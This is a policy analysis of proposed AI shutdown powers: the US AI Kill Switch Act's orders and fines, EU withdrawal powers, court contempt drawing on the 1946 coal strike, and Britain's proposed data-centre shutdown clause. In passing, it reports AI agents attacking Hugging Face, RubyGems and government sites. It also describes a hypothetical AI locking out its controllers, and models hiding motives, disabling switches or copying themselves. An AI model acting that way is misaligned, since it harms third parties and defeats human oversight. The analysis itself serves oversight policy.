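Yet the definition may exclude both events the sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Hugging Face attack began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents attacking another company have left that environment. This reading is sensible, but the bill attaches no such condition to "other structured testing". Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent combined OpenAI's GPT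 with the unreleased model, so an order might have covered one model but not the other.

In the Fable 5 case, there was no publicly known harm and the model had not escaped anyone's control. Lieu describes the bill as giving the government power over any model that "poses a catastrophic risk", but the text allows a shutdown order only after something has gone wrong. A "credible risk" matters only to the rules on what shutdown abilities companies must build.

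### The order and the duties that follow

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that protects computer networks and essential services. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent. Under the bill, the department would also consider graduated measures when it writes the rules on shutdown capability. For example, a company might slow a model's responses, give it fewer chips, disable one capability or move customers to an earlier version.

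After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, warn users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. It must do these things "as soon as practicable". The bill sets no deadline in hours, so the order would need to set one.

Preserving the weights protects evidence about what went wrong and lets the company restart the model if it wins its case, but it also leaves a defiant company with everything it needs to resume running it.

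The audit of the shutdown comes only after the company confirms that it obeyed. A company that openly refuses sends no confirmation and so never triggers the audit, though the department could still investigate and subpoena documents or testimony. Confirmation is more useful against a company that secretly disobeys, because it puts the company's claim on record. A knowingly false claim could be a crime under the general federal law against lying to the government.

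### Would a mandatory switch make AI systems less secure?

The policy analyst Luke O'Grady raises the main security objection in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* (2026). He argues that a mandatory shutdown mechanism is a deliberately built vulnerability, which attackers will look for and eventually exploit. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993, with a built-in way for the government to read the messages it encrypted. Within a year, researchers had found a serious flaw in that mechanism.

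O'Grady acknowledges that the comparison only partly fits. The Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. "Backdoor" is also a poor description because the bill gives officials no password or connection to a company's systems. They send an order, and the company's own staff carry it out.

The concern about availability is more serious. O'Grady expects AI agents to become part of banking, power grids and water systems, and a thief or disloyal employee could disrupt all of them with a control that stops a model everywhere at once. But a company that hosts its own model already has such a control. Anthropic cut off every user of two models in less than five hours, though no law required a switch. The danger added by the bill would depend on the regulations. A rule that several employees must approve a shutdown would make misuse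 harder and delay the shutdown by only minutes. The bill directs the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

O'Grady also warns that foreign governments may avoid American AI agents if US companies must keep a remote off switch ready. This commercial worry is fair, but the June order had already shown foreign customers that Washington could cause a worldwide shutdown without this law.

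Other critics doubt that the switch would work when it was needed. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. Semafor notes that models can hide their motives, disable a switch or copy themselves across the internet. The bill would treat such behaviour as a covered incident, but its remedy would be an order that the company might no longer be able to carry out.

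### A refusal, hour by hour

Suppose the department orders a company to stop a model at noon on a Monday, and the company refuses.

| Time after the order | What can happen under the bill | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | The department refers the refusal to the Attorney General, who can sue | None until a judge rules and the company obeys |
| Up to 48 hours | The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider | The order stays in force, but the model keeps running |
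| Up to 5 days after that request | The Secretary decides; if the deadline passes, the request fails automatically | None |
| Up to 60 days | The company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order | None, unless the court suspends the order |
| Probably weeks or months | The department gives notice, holds a hearing and imposes a fine | None, unless the company gives in |

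The request for reconsideration does little for the company because it does not suspend the order, and the official who issued the order also decides the request. If the company files at the last moment, it may not get an answer until the following Monday.

The company would do better to go to the appeals court on the first afternoon. The bill does not prevent that court from granting a stay, and general administrative law allows a court to suspend an agency's order while reviewing it. If the court did, the company could lawfully keep the model running.

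The government's quickest route is also through a court. The department can refer a case to the Attorney General as soon as it believes a violation has occurred, is occurring or "is about to occur", so it need not wait for Monday's deadline if the company has already announced its refusal. The Attorney General can then ask a district court for "appropriate relief", which the bill does not define but which would ordinarily include an injunction. A judge could grant a temporary restraining order the same day. A company that still refused would be in contempt of court, which can bring fines or jail.

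In the earlier hypothetical case, H.R. 9917 could remove most of the 5 hours spent finding legal authority. If it removed all 5, the halt would still take 73.5 hours.

### When $20 million a day is worth paying

The maximum fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in November. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Next Web. Those figures average about $185 million a day for Anthropic and $109 million for OpenAI, so the maximum fine would equal about 11% of Anthropic's daily revenue and 18% of OpenAI's.

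| Company | Revenue per day | Maximum fine as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $185 million | 11% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $109 million | 18% |
| A company just above the bill's $500 million threshold | $1.4 million | 1,460% |

The smallest company the bill covers could hardly survive a month of daily fines, while the two largest developers could pay them for some time, though at a heavy cost.

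Whether a company would pay the fine rather than comply depends on the model's revenue, minus the costs the company would save by shutting it down. If half of each dollar of revenue remains after paying for the electricity and computers that serve the model, the company breaks even on defiance when the model brings in $40 million a day. That is about 22 per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue, or 37 per cent of OpenAI's. Either company could earn that much from a leading model, so on this calculation alone, refusing could be profitable.

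Other considerations make defiance more tempting. Customers who move to a competitor during a shutdown may not return. If the company sees an even chance that a judge will cancel both the order and the fine, the expected fine falls to $10 million a day. The department must also weigh factors such as culpability and good faith, so the fine may be lower than the maximum. A company that needs only two more weeks to finish something valuable would risk at most $280 million in fines.

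But paying the fine does not give a company permission to continue. The Attorney General can meanwhile ask a judge for an injunction, and large customers may not want to rely on a model that the government has declared dangerous. For most companies, these risks probably outweigh the fine.

The fine for other violations, such as failing to maintain a shutdown capability, is at most $2 million a day, or about 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. A company could find it cheaper to neglect the shutdown capability than to build it properly, at least until an emergency.

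### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Union already has a comparable power. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. Both articles have applied since August 2, 2026. The underlying duties on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but models that were on the market before then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

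The Commission can act to enforce a provider's legal duties or to address a serious risk found in an evaluation, without waiting for an incident like those in the American bill. But its power concerns the European market, so a company could withdraw a model there and still run it internally or sell it elsewhere. The process may begin with a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission must hear the company before fining it.

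The European fine is capped at 3 per cent of annual turnover, whereas the American fine grows every day. If Anthropic earned $68 billion in a year, four times its revenue in the latest quarter, the European cap would be about $2 billion, which the American fine could reach after 102 days. But the cap is based on the previous year's turnover, which makes it a weak deterrent for a company growing this fast. A fine that the Commission imposed in 2026 would depend on turnover in 2025. At the $1.4 billion Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2025, annual turnover would be $5.6 billion and the maximum fine $168 million, or about eight days at the American rate.

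### Thirty days to correct a mistake

Under H.R. 9917, a lapse does not count as a violation if it is either "de minimis" (too small to matter) or the result of a technical defect, and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This makes sense for a late report or a faulty telemetry feed, but the provision applies to the whole section, including emergency orders.

An open refusal could not plausibly qualify as a technical defect, but a company that left copies of a model running on a partner's servers might well claim that this was one. The bill does not define the term or specify whether the 30-day correction period starts when the company or the department discovers the problem. If the claim succeeded, the company could avoid up to $600 million in fines while part of the system kept running for a month. Congress could prevent this by excluding emergency orders from the correction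 period.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to models before release, takes a simpler approach. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the Attorney General would give a company notice and seven days to comply before enforcement began. The fine would then be at least $100,000 a day. A week is reasonable for a missed test but far too long if a system is causing harm.

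### What the bill leaves out

H.R. 9917 creates no criminal offence. Under the export order in June, a person who wilfully kept the models available to foreigners could have faced up to 20 years in prison. Under this bill, an executive who defied a shutdown order would risk only the company's money until a court became involved. The bill would be weaker in this respect than the law it is meant to improve on.

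The Act also gives officials no power to act directly, so they could not enter a data centre and switch off the servers, as a British proposal would allow. They could not order an electricity company to disconnect the site, or tell a cloud company to stop renting machines to the developer unless the cloud company was itself a covered entity. The Attorney General might ask a judge to bind electricity or cloud companies, within the usual limits on injunctions against companies that are not parties to the case.

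The bill's remaining gap is models that a company keeps to itself. A developer could use a powerful system for its own research, or train one for months, without offering it to anyone else. A system can be dangerous before its developer sells it, and one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was still unreleased. Lieu presents the freedom to train as an advantage, telling CNBC that "we don't slow down how they build their models".

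## Court injunctions and contempt: the 1946 coal strike

A company that defied an order under the AI Kill Switch Act could face a judge the same day, because the Attorney General could sue at once. But a company willing to defy the government might also defy the judge. In November 1946 the United Mine Workers, the coal miners' union, went on strike nationwide despite a temporary restraining order, and its president, John L. Lewis, held out for nineteen days.

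### From the order to the miners' return

President Harry Truman had seized the soft-coal mines in May 1946, after the union and the mine owners failed to agree on a contract. He used a wartime statute that had expired by the time he seized the steel mills in 1952. The owners' managers stayed on, but the government signed its own contract with Lewis. By autumn Lewis wanted better terms, and on November 15 he gave notice that the contract would end at midnight on November 20. Miners did not work without a contract, so the notice was in effect a call to strike.

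*The Miners' Case and the Public Interest* (Wieck, 1947) dates the government's decision to fight Lewis in court to a White House meeting on the night of November 16. Two days later its lawyers went to Judge T. Alan Goldsborough in Washington with sworn statements from eight officials, including the secretaries of war and the navy and the acting surgeon general. Goldsborough granted a restraining order that day, barring Lewis and the union from keeping the notice in effect or encouraging a strike.

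| Date | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, 1946 | Goldsborough issues the restraining order | 0 |
| November 21 | The full strike begins | 3 |
| December 3 | Goldsborough finds Lewis and the union in contempt | 15 |
| December 4 | He fines the union $3.5 million and Lewis $10,000 | 16 |
| December 7 | Lewis calls off the strike | 19 |
| December 9 | Miners return to work | 21 |
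| March 6, 1947 | The Supreme Court upholds the contempt convictions | 108 |
| March 19 | Lewis withdraws the notice | 121 |

The Charlotte News (1946) reported that the mines were close to normal production by December 10. But Lewis left in place the notice that the judge had forbidden, so full obedience took four months. An AI company could likewise comply only in part, by closing its public service while letting a training run continue.

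In the twelve days between the start of the full strike and the finding of contempt, Goldsborough summoned the defendants, heard their objections to his authority and tried them. The government's lawyer, John Sonnett, then proposed a fine of $250,000 for each of the fourteen days the miners had been out. According to the magazine Time, the union had about $13.5 million in its treasury, so the total fine came to roughly a quarter of that. Sonnett thought jail would make Lewis a martyr, so he did not ask for it. Goldsborough would have preferred prison but deferred to the government, according to The Press (1946), a New Zealand newspaper.

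Lewis gave in three days after the fines, but they were only part of the pressure on him. Sonnett was willing to let the court suspend the judgment during an appeal if the union posted a bond, but he threatened to seek further penalties if the strike went on. Truman was about to address the nation by radio. Other unions were angry because the coal shortage had put tens of thousands of their members out of work, and Time reported that more and more miners were working despite the strike. The government had also just asked the Supreme Court to take the case, which let Lewis present his retreat as respect for the Court.

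### Obey first, argue later

Lewis had a serious argument that the order was illegal, because the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 bars federal courts from issuing injunctions in most labour disputes. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four in *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), holding that Congress had not meant the Act to cover disputes between the government and its own employees.

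The Court gave a second reason that was sufficient on its own. Even if the Act applied, the judge could order both sides to keep things as they were while he decided whether he had authority over the case. Anyone who disobeyed in the meantime could be convicted of criminal contempt. Otherwise a strike could cause harm before a judge could decide whether he had the power to stop it.

According to Wieck's tally, five justices accepted this reasoning, two rejected it, and two took no position. Felix Frankfurter and Robert Jackson believed the Norris-LaGuardia Act forbade the order but still voted to uphold the convictions.

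An AI company that considers a court's shutdown order unlawful is in the same position as Lewis. It can ask the judge to cancel the order or ask a higher court for a stay, but it has to keep the model off until one of them agrees. If it keeps the model running and wins its appeal a month later, it can still be convicted of contempt for that month.

The rule covers court orders. A company that ignores an agency's order can often defend itself later by showing that the order was unlawful, unless Congress has ruled out that defence. If Anthropic had defied the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026, it could have argued at trial that using a model over the internet is not an export. That argument would not have excused defying a judge's order to take the models offline. The government therefore has good reason to seek a court order even when it can issue a halt order itself.

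A court also can't rely on the rule if its claim to authority is frivolous. And if a higher court cancels an order, a judge can no longer use fines or jail to make anyone comply with it, but can still punish earlier disobedience.

### Why the Court cut the union's fine

Goldsborough had found the union guilty of both civil and criminal contempt and imposed a single fine of $3.5 million. Justice Wiley Rutledge objected in his dissent that nobody could tell how much of it was punishment, how much was meant to force compliance and how much was compensation. The government admitted that the fine served all three purposes.

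The majority ordered the union to pay $700,000 as punishment. The union would owe the other $2.8 million of the fine only if it failed to show, within five days of the U.S. Supreme Court's formal mandate, that it had fully obeyed the lower court's orders. On March 17 the Court shortened the usual wait for that mandate, and Lewis withdrew the notice two days later.

A fine for past disobedience gives the offender little reason to stop, because the money is owed either way. But the union could avoid the conditional part, 80 per cent of the original fine, by obeying the court. In April 1947, during another stoppage, Goldsborough indicated that the union might still have to pay the full $3.5 million if Lewis did not act in good faith. Time reported that Lewis soon ordered the miners back, though many had already been returning on their own.

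Jail can also be used either to punish or to coerce. An executive sentenced to thirty days for defying an order serves the thirty days even if the company shuts the model down on the first morning. Coercion is far more useful in an emergency, because the judge jails the executive until the model stops, and the executive can get out by giving the instruction to shut it down.

The Court told judges setting a coercive fine to consider the harm that continued defiance would cause, how well the fine was likely to work, and what the defendant could afford. The $20 million daily cap in H.R. 9917 would not bind a judge enforcing an injunction. The judge could set a fine large enough to make every day of defiance unprofitable, even for a company of Anthropic's size. However, a very large fine may count as punishment, which could entitle the company to a jury trial and delay the result.

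### Asking a judge for a restraining order today

If an AI company refuses a halt order and the Justice Department wants a restraining order by evening, the department's lawyers need a complaint that identifies the law the company is breaking. They also need sworn statements from people who know what the system is doing, where it runs and what harm it may cause within hours. Judges usually also ask whether the government is likely to win and whether the harm it fears outweighs the harm of a shutdown.

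Before a judge can issue the order without hearing the company, the government must show irreparable injury. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as published by the University of Iowa, its lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts to give notice and why the judge should not require it. Evidence that the company would use a warning to copy the weights abroad would be a good reason not to require notice. If the company has already refused openly, a telephone call to its lawyers takes little time and removes a possible ground for attacking the order.

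The judge must describe the forbidden or required acts in reasonable detail, not simply refer to another document. An order to "comply with the Secretary's directive of Monday" would therefore be defective. A usable order would name the models, specify whether training and internal use must stop, and cover copies on rented machines.

The judge can extend the order's initial fourteen-day limit once for good cause, by another fourteen days or by longer if the company agrees. The company can ask the judge to cancel the order on two days' notice, or less if the judge allows. Meanwhile, the judge must hold a hearing as early as possible on a preliminary injunction, which would last longer.

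Unlike a private plaintiff, the federal government does not have to put up security to cover the other side's losses in case the order turns out to be wrong. This makes it easier for officials to act quickly, but a company shut down by mistake would have no security from which to recover its lost revenue.

The order also binds outsiders who knowingly act together with the company, and formal delivery is unnecessary, so the government could email it to every cloud company hosting the model. A cloud company that read the order and kept running the model for the developer would risk contempt. A utility that merely continued its normal electricity supply would have a better defence, so if the government wants the power cut, it has reason to name the utility in the lawsuit.

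### An order in a day, a contempt case in thirteen months

Judges can move fast enough. On Saturday, March 15, 2025, the Trump administration was preparing to fly hundreds of detainees to a prison in El Salvador under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The detainees hurried to court for a restraining order (D.C. Circuit, 2025), and Chief Judge James Boasberg granted one the same day. That order was against the government, but federal officials can seek one through the same procedure under Rule 65.

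Two planes were already in the air when Boasberg told officials to turn them around, and the administration let them continue, according to JURIST's *US appellate court ends contempt inquiry over migrant deportations* (2026). Boasberg found that officials had "deliberately flouted" his order. The Supreme Court vacated the order about a month after he issued it.

Under the rule from the miners' case, that did not excuse the earlier disobedience, and Boasberg pursued criminal contempt. But an appeals panel threw out his first finding, two to one. According to JURIST's *DC Circuit halts contempt case over Tren de Aragua deportations*, the majority reasoned that the order was too ambiguous to support criminal contempt and that Boasberg had used the threat of contempt to coerce officials after the order no longer existed. On April 14, 2026, nearly thirteen months after the flights, another divided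 panel ended his inquiry. Just Security called the violation clear and said Boasberg had spent about a year trying to establish who was responsible. The ACLU's *Contempt Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling shielded officials from any further inquiry.

An AI company would get less sympathy from the executive branch than these officials did, since the Justice Department would be opposing it. But the company could still dispute the order's wording. If an AI agent had already sent out instructions when the judge ruled, the company might claim that an order to "stop the model" did not require it to recall them. Drafting the order clearly would take a few extra minutes and could determine whether anyone is punished.

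### When a judge can't or won't help

In 1946 the government could sue because its seizure of the mines had given it a contract with the union. It doesn't have a contract like that with every AI developer. To get a court to shut down a model, officials have to show that the company is violating a law or some other legal duty, not merely that they consider the model dangerous. H.R. 9917 would create such a duty, but the bill has not passed.

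Florida is trying to restrain OpenAI through the courts without an AI shutdown law. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company on June 1, 2026 (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). On September 28 he asked a state court to stop it from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He cited several incidents involving OpenAI's agents as evidence (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The agents had attacked Hugging Face, targeted RubyGems (a service for programmers), and tried to hack US government websites. He also argued that OpenAI had publicly endorsed the kind of restraint he was requesting.

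Uthmeier's lawsuit rests on consumer-protection claims. These support his requests about misleading safety statements and children's data fairly well, but they less clearly justify stopping the development of a model that no consumer has used. A judge who agreed that OpenAI had misled customers could order it to correct its advertising without restricting its training runs.

The case also lost time over which court should hear it. By mid-July it was before a federal judge, and Florida wanted it back in state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). The judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The request for an injunction came 119 days after the original lawsuit. The US government could avoid the dispute over courts by suing in federal court from the start.

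Waiting can weaken the case for an emergency order. In July 2026 the AI company xAI asked a federal judge to block a Minnesota law against apps that create fake nude images. xAI filed three days before the law took effect, although the governor had signed the law nearly three months earlier. Judge Donovan Frank refused the restraining order. Techdirt quotes his conclusion that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". Officials who watched a risky model for weeks before suing could expect the same response, unless they could point to something new.

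A judge may also rule for the company. In August 2026, a judge barred the Trump administration from enforcing measures meant to cut Anthropic off from federal business, finding that the measures unconstitutionally punished protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. If a shutdown order came soon after a public quarrel, the company would cite that ruling. Even if the government won in district court, an appeals court could stay the decision.

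### Marshals and court-appointed engineers

US marshals carry out the orders of federal courts. They can deliver an order, arrest anyone held in contempt and seize property under a writ (a written court command). Where an injunction enforces federal law, they can make a civil contempt arrest in any federal district, so an executive can't avoid arrest by leaving the state. But an order requiring a company to shut down its model does not by itself authorise marshals to enter the building and unplug the servers.

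Under Rule 70, if a party fails to perform a specific act by the deadline in a judgment, the court can appoint someone else to do it at that party's expense, and the act has the same legal effect as if the party had done it. A judge could appoint an independent engineer, or the cloud company that hosts the servers, to shut them down, and could send marshals in case anyone interfered. The party that won the order can also obtain a writ to seize the disobedient party's property. That could include servers the developer owns, though probably not ones it rents.

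To use Rule 70, the government should ask for an order that sets a specific act and a deadline, such as "shut down these servers by 6 p.m." If the order only forbids the company to operate the model, the judge has no specific act to assign to someone else.

The rule may not be available on the first night, because it applies to judgments, and the federal rules treat an order as a judgment only if a party can appeal it. A party can normally appeal a preliminary injunction but not a temporary restraining order. A judge might find another basis for sending in an engineer sooner, but the company would have grounds to object. Seeking a preliminary injunction within days is safer, though it requires notice to the company.

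This remedy would have been of little use against Lewis, because no court could have appointed replacements for hundreds of thousands of miners. William Green, the president of the American Federation of Labor, said in 1946 that neither troops nor injunctions could produce a ton of coal. By contrast, a few engineers can switch off a data centre, but to stop one model while leaving other customers' work running, they would need the administrators' passwords or the help of someone who had them.

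## The British proposal to let officials switch off a data centre

An American judge may be able to send an engineer to shut down a company's servers, but only after the government has sued. In 2026 a group of British MPs proposed letting the government act first and go to court afterwards. Their amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, new clause 12, would let ministers take the power to directly close a data centre or turn off AI systems inside it. The government rejected the idea in September. It prefers a power already in the bill, under which ministers give orders and fine companies that disobey.

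### The government's power to give directions

The bill updates Britain's 2018 cyber-security rules for essential services such as energy, water, transport and health, and extends them to data centres above a certain size. It also lets the Secretary of State give a "direction" to a company the rules cover. According to the government's policy paper *Power to direct regulated entities*, the minister can do this only if a compromise of a relevant computer system, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security, and only if the direction is necessary and proportionate. The minister must consult the company first unless doing so would harm national security.

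A direction specifies what the company must do or stop doing, and by when. The paper's examples are modest, such as searching a network for signs of a foreign intruder. But the power is broad enough that a minister could probably order a data centre to shut down certain servers if no milder step would remove the threat.

If the company refuses, the minister first sends it a notification of contravention. The company can then argue its side. After considering its arguments, the minister may issue a confirmation decision, which can demand immediate compliance and impose a civil penalty. The maximum is £17 million or 10 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, and a continuing breach can cost up to £100,000 a day. The policy paper gives no timetable for these steps, and a company that uses its right to reply could easily keep a system running for days before it owes anything.

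The daily penalty is less than 1 per cent of the $20 million a day in the American AI Kill Switch Act, and would take 170 days to reach £17 million. The penalty based on turnover is a more serious threat, since a data-centre company with sales of £2 billion could owe £200 million. The threat is smaller for a foreign developer, because the government intends to presume that only the turnover of the company that received the direction counts. A small British subsidiary might therefore face a maximum of £17 million, however much its parent earned.

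A company can ask a court for judicial review of a direction. In England this does not automatically suspend the direction, although a judge can suspend it while considering the case. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wanted to add a full appeal to a tribunal. According to UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), his amendment would suspend any penalty until the tribunal ruled. The company would still have to obey the direction in the meantime.

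Regulators can inspect a company's premises to check whether it has complied, but this power would not let them switch anything off. If the company kept refusing, ministers would probably have to ask the High Court for an injunction and rely on the threat of contempt of court.

### The emergency test in new clause 12

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP from Leeds, proposed the clause with help from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Eleven other MPs signed it, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman and Labour's John McDonnell. Sobel told The Telegraph that the gap between the threat and Britain's preparedness was "untenable", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

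As published in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the clause would not create the power by itself. It would allow the Secretary of State to create it through regulations, so there would be nothing to use in an emergency until a minister had made them. The minister could then order a shutdown on reasonable grounds to believe that:

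- there is a security or operational compromise of computer systems that essential services rely on;
- the use or operation of an AI system caused or contributed to it, whether or not the AI acted autonomously;
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

The proposal defines "catastrophic" more mildly than the word suggests. The definition covers a reasonable likelihood of contributing to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs laboratory tests for the National Health Service, and delayed 11,000 appointments. If a gang did the same today using code partly written by a chatbot, a minister could argue that all three conditions were met, even if the chatbot had never escaped anyone's control.

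The test is narrow in other ways. The compromise must already exist, whereas the government's own power also covers threats. An attack from British servers on a foreign company such as Hugging Face would probably not count, because the company would not be providing an essential service in Britain. The AI system must also be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, which excludes unreleased models.

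As drafted, the clause would not let a minister stop a project to develop superintelligent AI in Britain until the developer had made the system available and it had helped to damage something important. This undercuts a claim by one of the clause's supporters, ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti. He said the clause would help if someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

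### Shutdown equipment, secure channels and exercises

The regulations would have to make data centre operators prepare for a shutdown order, including by installing any equipment they need to carry one out. For a site with many customers, this might mean separate power controls for each group of servers and an up-to-date record of who uses which machines. Without these, the only practical way to stop one customer's model might be to shut down the whole building.

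Operators would also have to provide a secure channel for the Secretary of State to contact them. Staff need to know that an order to shut down is genuine, because forging one would be an easy way to sabotage a data centre. The channel only carries instructions and does not let a minister shut down the data centre remotely, so it avoids some of the danger that critics see in a built-in off switch.

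Regular exercises would test whether staff could receive an order safely and carry it out. They could also show whether stopped work restarted automatically at another site, although the clause doesn't specifically require operators to check this. After a real shutdown, a data centre could reopen only once its operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The minister would also have to publish guidance for planning and licensing authorities. A council might then make permission to build conditional on including shutdown equipment, which is much cheaper to install during construction than to add later.

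These duties would be useful even if ministers never used the power to enter a site, because an operator willing to obey must also be able to find the right servers.

### Closing premises and turning off systems

Breaking a requirement in these regulations would be a criminal offence. If the Secretary of State reasonably believed that someone had committed the offence, was committing it or might be about to, the regulations could allow the minister, or a person the minister designated, to "close premises", "turn off systems or require that they be turned off", and take any other action necessary to control the risk.

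The clause makes it an offence to breach the duties to prepare, but does not expressly make it an offence to refuse the shutdown order itself. An operator could install the equipment, hold every exercise and then ignore the order, and its lawyers would argue that officials had no right to enter. The clause's list of requirements is not exhaustive, so ministers could add a duty to obey the order in the regulations, but it would be safer for Parliament to put that duty in the Act.

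The same wording could also give officials too much power. An operator that had skipped an exercise would have committed the offence, so on a literal reading officials could close its building even if there was no emergency. A court would probably find that disproportionate, but new clause 12, unlike the government's own power, does not expressly require ministers to act proportionately. British data centres hold patient records and run financial systems, and A-Team Insight warns that, without good records of what depends on what, authorities may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling services far beyond the incident.

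A direct action power would save a lot of time. In the hypothetical case at the start, a halt took 78.5 hours, including 72 for the operator's refusal and 5 for the search for a legal authority. If regulations under new clause 12 were already in force, the model would stop after 7.5 hours, assuming the minister took one hour to issue the order, officials and engineers took six hours to reach the site and the shutdown took half an hour. The team could save up to another hour by setting off while lawyers were still drafting the order.

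### Review by the High Court afterwards

After acting, the government would have to give the operator written notice "as soon as reasonably practicable" of what it had done and why. It would also have to tell the operator of its right to apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones or order compensation. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of any order and try to arrange a debate in each House.

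Under new clause 12, delay would hurt the operator, because its model would already be off while it waited for a judge to rule. An American company that challenges a halt order, by contrast, may be able to keep its model running until the ruling. A mistaken shutdown under the clause would cause harm before any judge had heard the operator's side.

Compensation is the main protection against such mistakes. It would leave an innocent operator better off than a company shut down by an American restraining order, which has no government security to claim against. But the clause has no test for when compensation is due. It mentions only the operator's or provider's right to apply, so a hospital that lost access to its records might need another legal basis for a claim. The prospect of a large bill might also discourage a minister from acting on weak evidence, but it would be dangerous if it delayed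 a shutdown when the evidence was strong.

### What the Lords version changed

Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, proposed a revised version in the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). It extended the duties to "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale. This was a clear improvement because a company that owns a building may not know which of its customers' servers run a particular model, but the model's developer does.

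The revised emergency test also covered harm from any AI system operating from a data centre, including one the public couldn't use. If an unreleased model had attacked essential services, ministers could shut down the data centre. They couldn't order the shutdown of the model alone, because that power still applied only to AI systems in wide use. Ministers would still have to wait for a compromise before acting.

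| | Government's power to direct | New clause 12 | Lords version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies under the cyber-security rules, including data centres | Data centre operators | Data centre operators and large AI providers |
| Trigger | Actual or threatened compromise that risks national security | Actual compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | Actual compromise that poses a catastrophic risk |
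| Punishment | Up to £17 million or 10% of turnover; up to £100,000 a day for a continuing breach | Criminal offence with no stated penalty | Up to two years in prison, a fine or both |
| Can officials switch systems off? | No | Yes, once regulations allow it | Yes, once regulations allow it |

The Lords version introduced a new mistake. Adding a paragraph on prison terms moved the direct action powers from subsection 6 to subsection 7, but the duty to give notice and explain the right to go to court still referred to subsection 6. Read literally, that duty applied to the prison terms. The mistake would be easy to correct, but a company challenging a shutdown would certainly have noticed it.

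### From the Commons in June to the government's clause in October

The House of Commons debated new clause 12 on June 16, 2026, along with more than forty other new clauses and amendments, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Many of the others dealt with more familiar questions, such as Britain's dependence on American cloud companies. MPs rejected a proposed strategy on that subject by 255 votes to 77, as recorded in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill went to the Lords the next day without new clause 12.

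The minister who opened the Lords debate on July 14 argued that in exceptional cases even secondary legislation (regulations that ministers make under an Act) would be too slow. She described the power to give directions as one of the bill's "essential last-resort levers", according to Westminster Brief. The Earl of Effingham, speaking for the Conservatives, pointed out that artificial intelligence did not appear to feature in the bill at all.

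In early September Clement-Jones called the shutdown power a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system before it reached critical infrastructure (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*; see also Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The bill was then in Grand Committee, where peers do not vote, so an amendment the government opposes cannot pass at that stage. On September 11 the Cabinet Office rejected the proposal, saying the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*).

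Ministers were meanwhile seeking to extend their power to give directions so that it covered companies outside the existing rules. Amendments that the UK Parliament published on September 4 would allow this if a company carried out essential activities or supplied goods or services that such activities depended on. An AI developer might qualify if electricity companies came to rely on its model. A minister would first have to name the company, or its type of business, in regulations. In an urgent case, the regulations could take effect without Parliament's prior approval, but they would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them.

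On October 19 the government proposed a clause specifically about AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause is meant to show how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026) is more critical in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reading the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems, make developers run tests and sanction those that refuse. Inspection and testing might reveal a dangerous model earlier, but they would not stop it.

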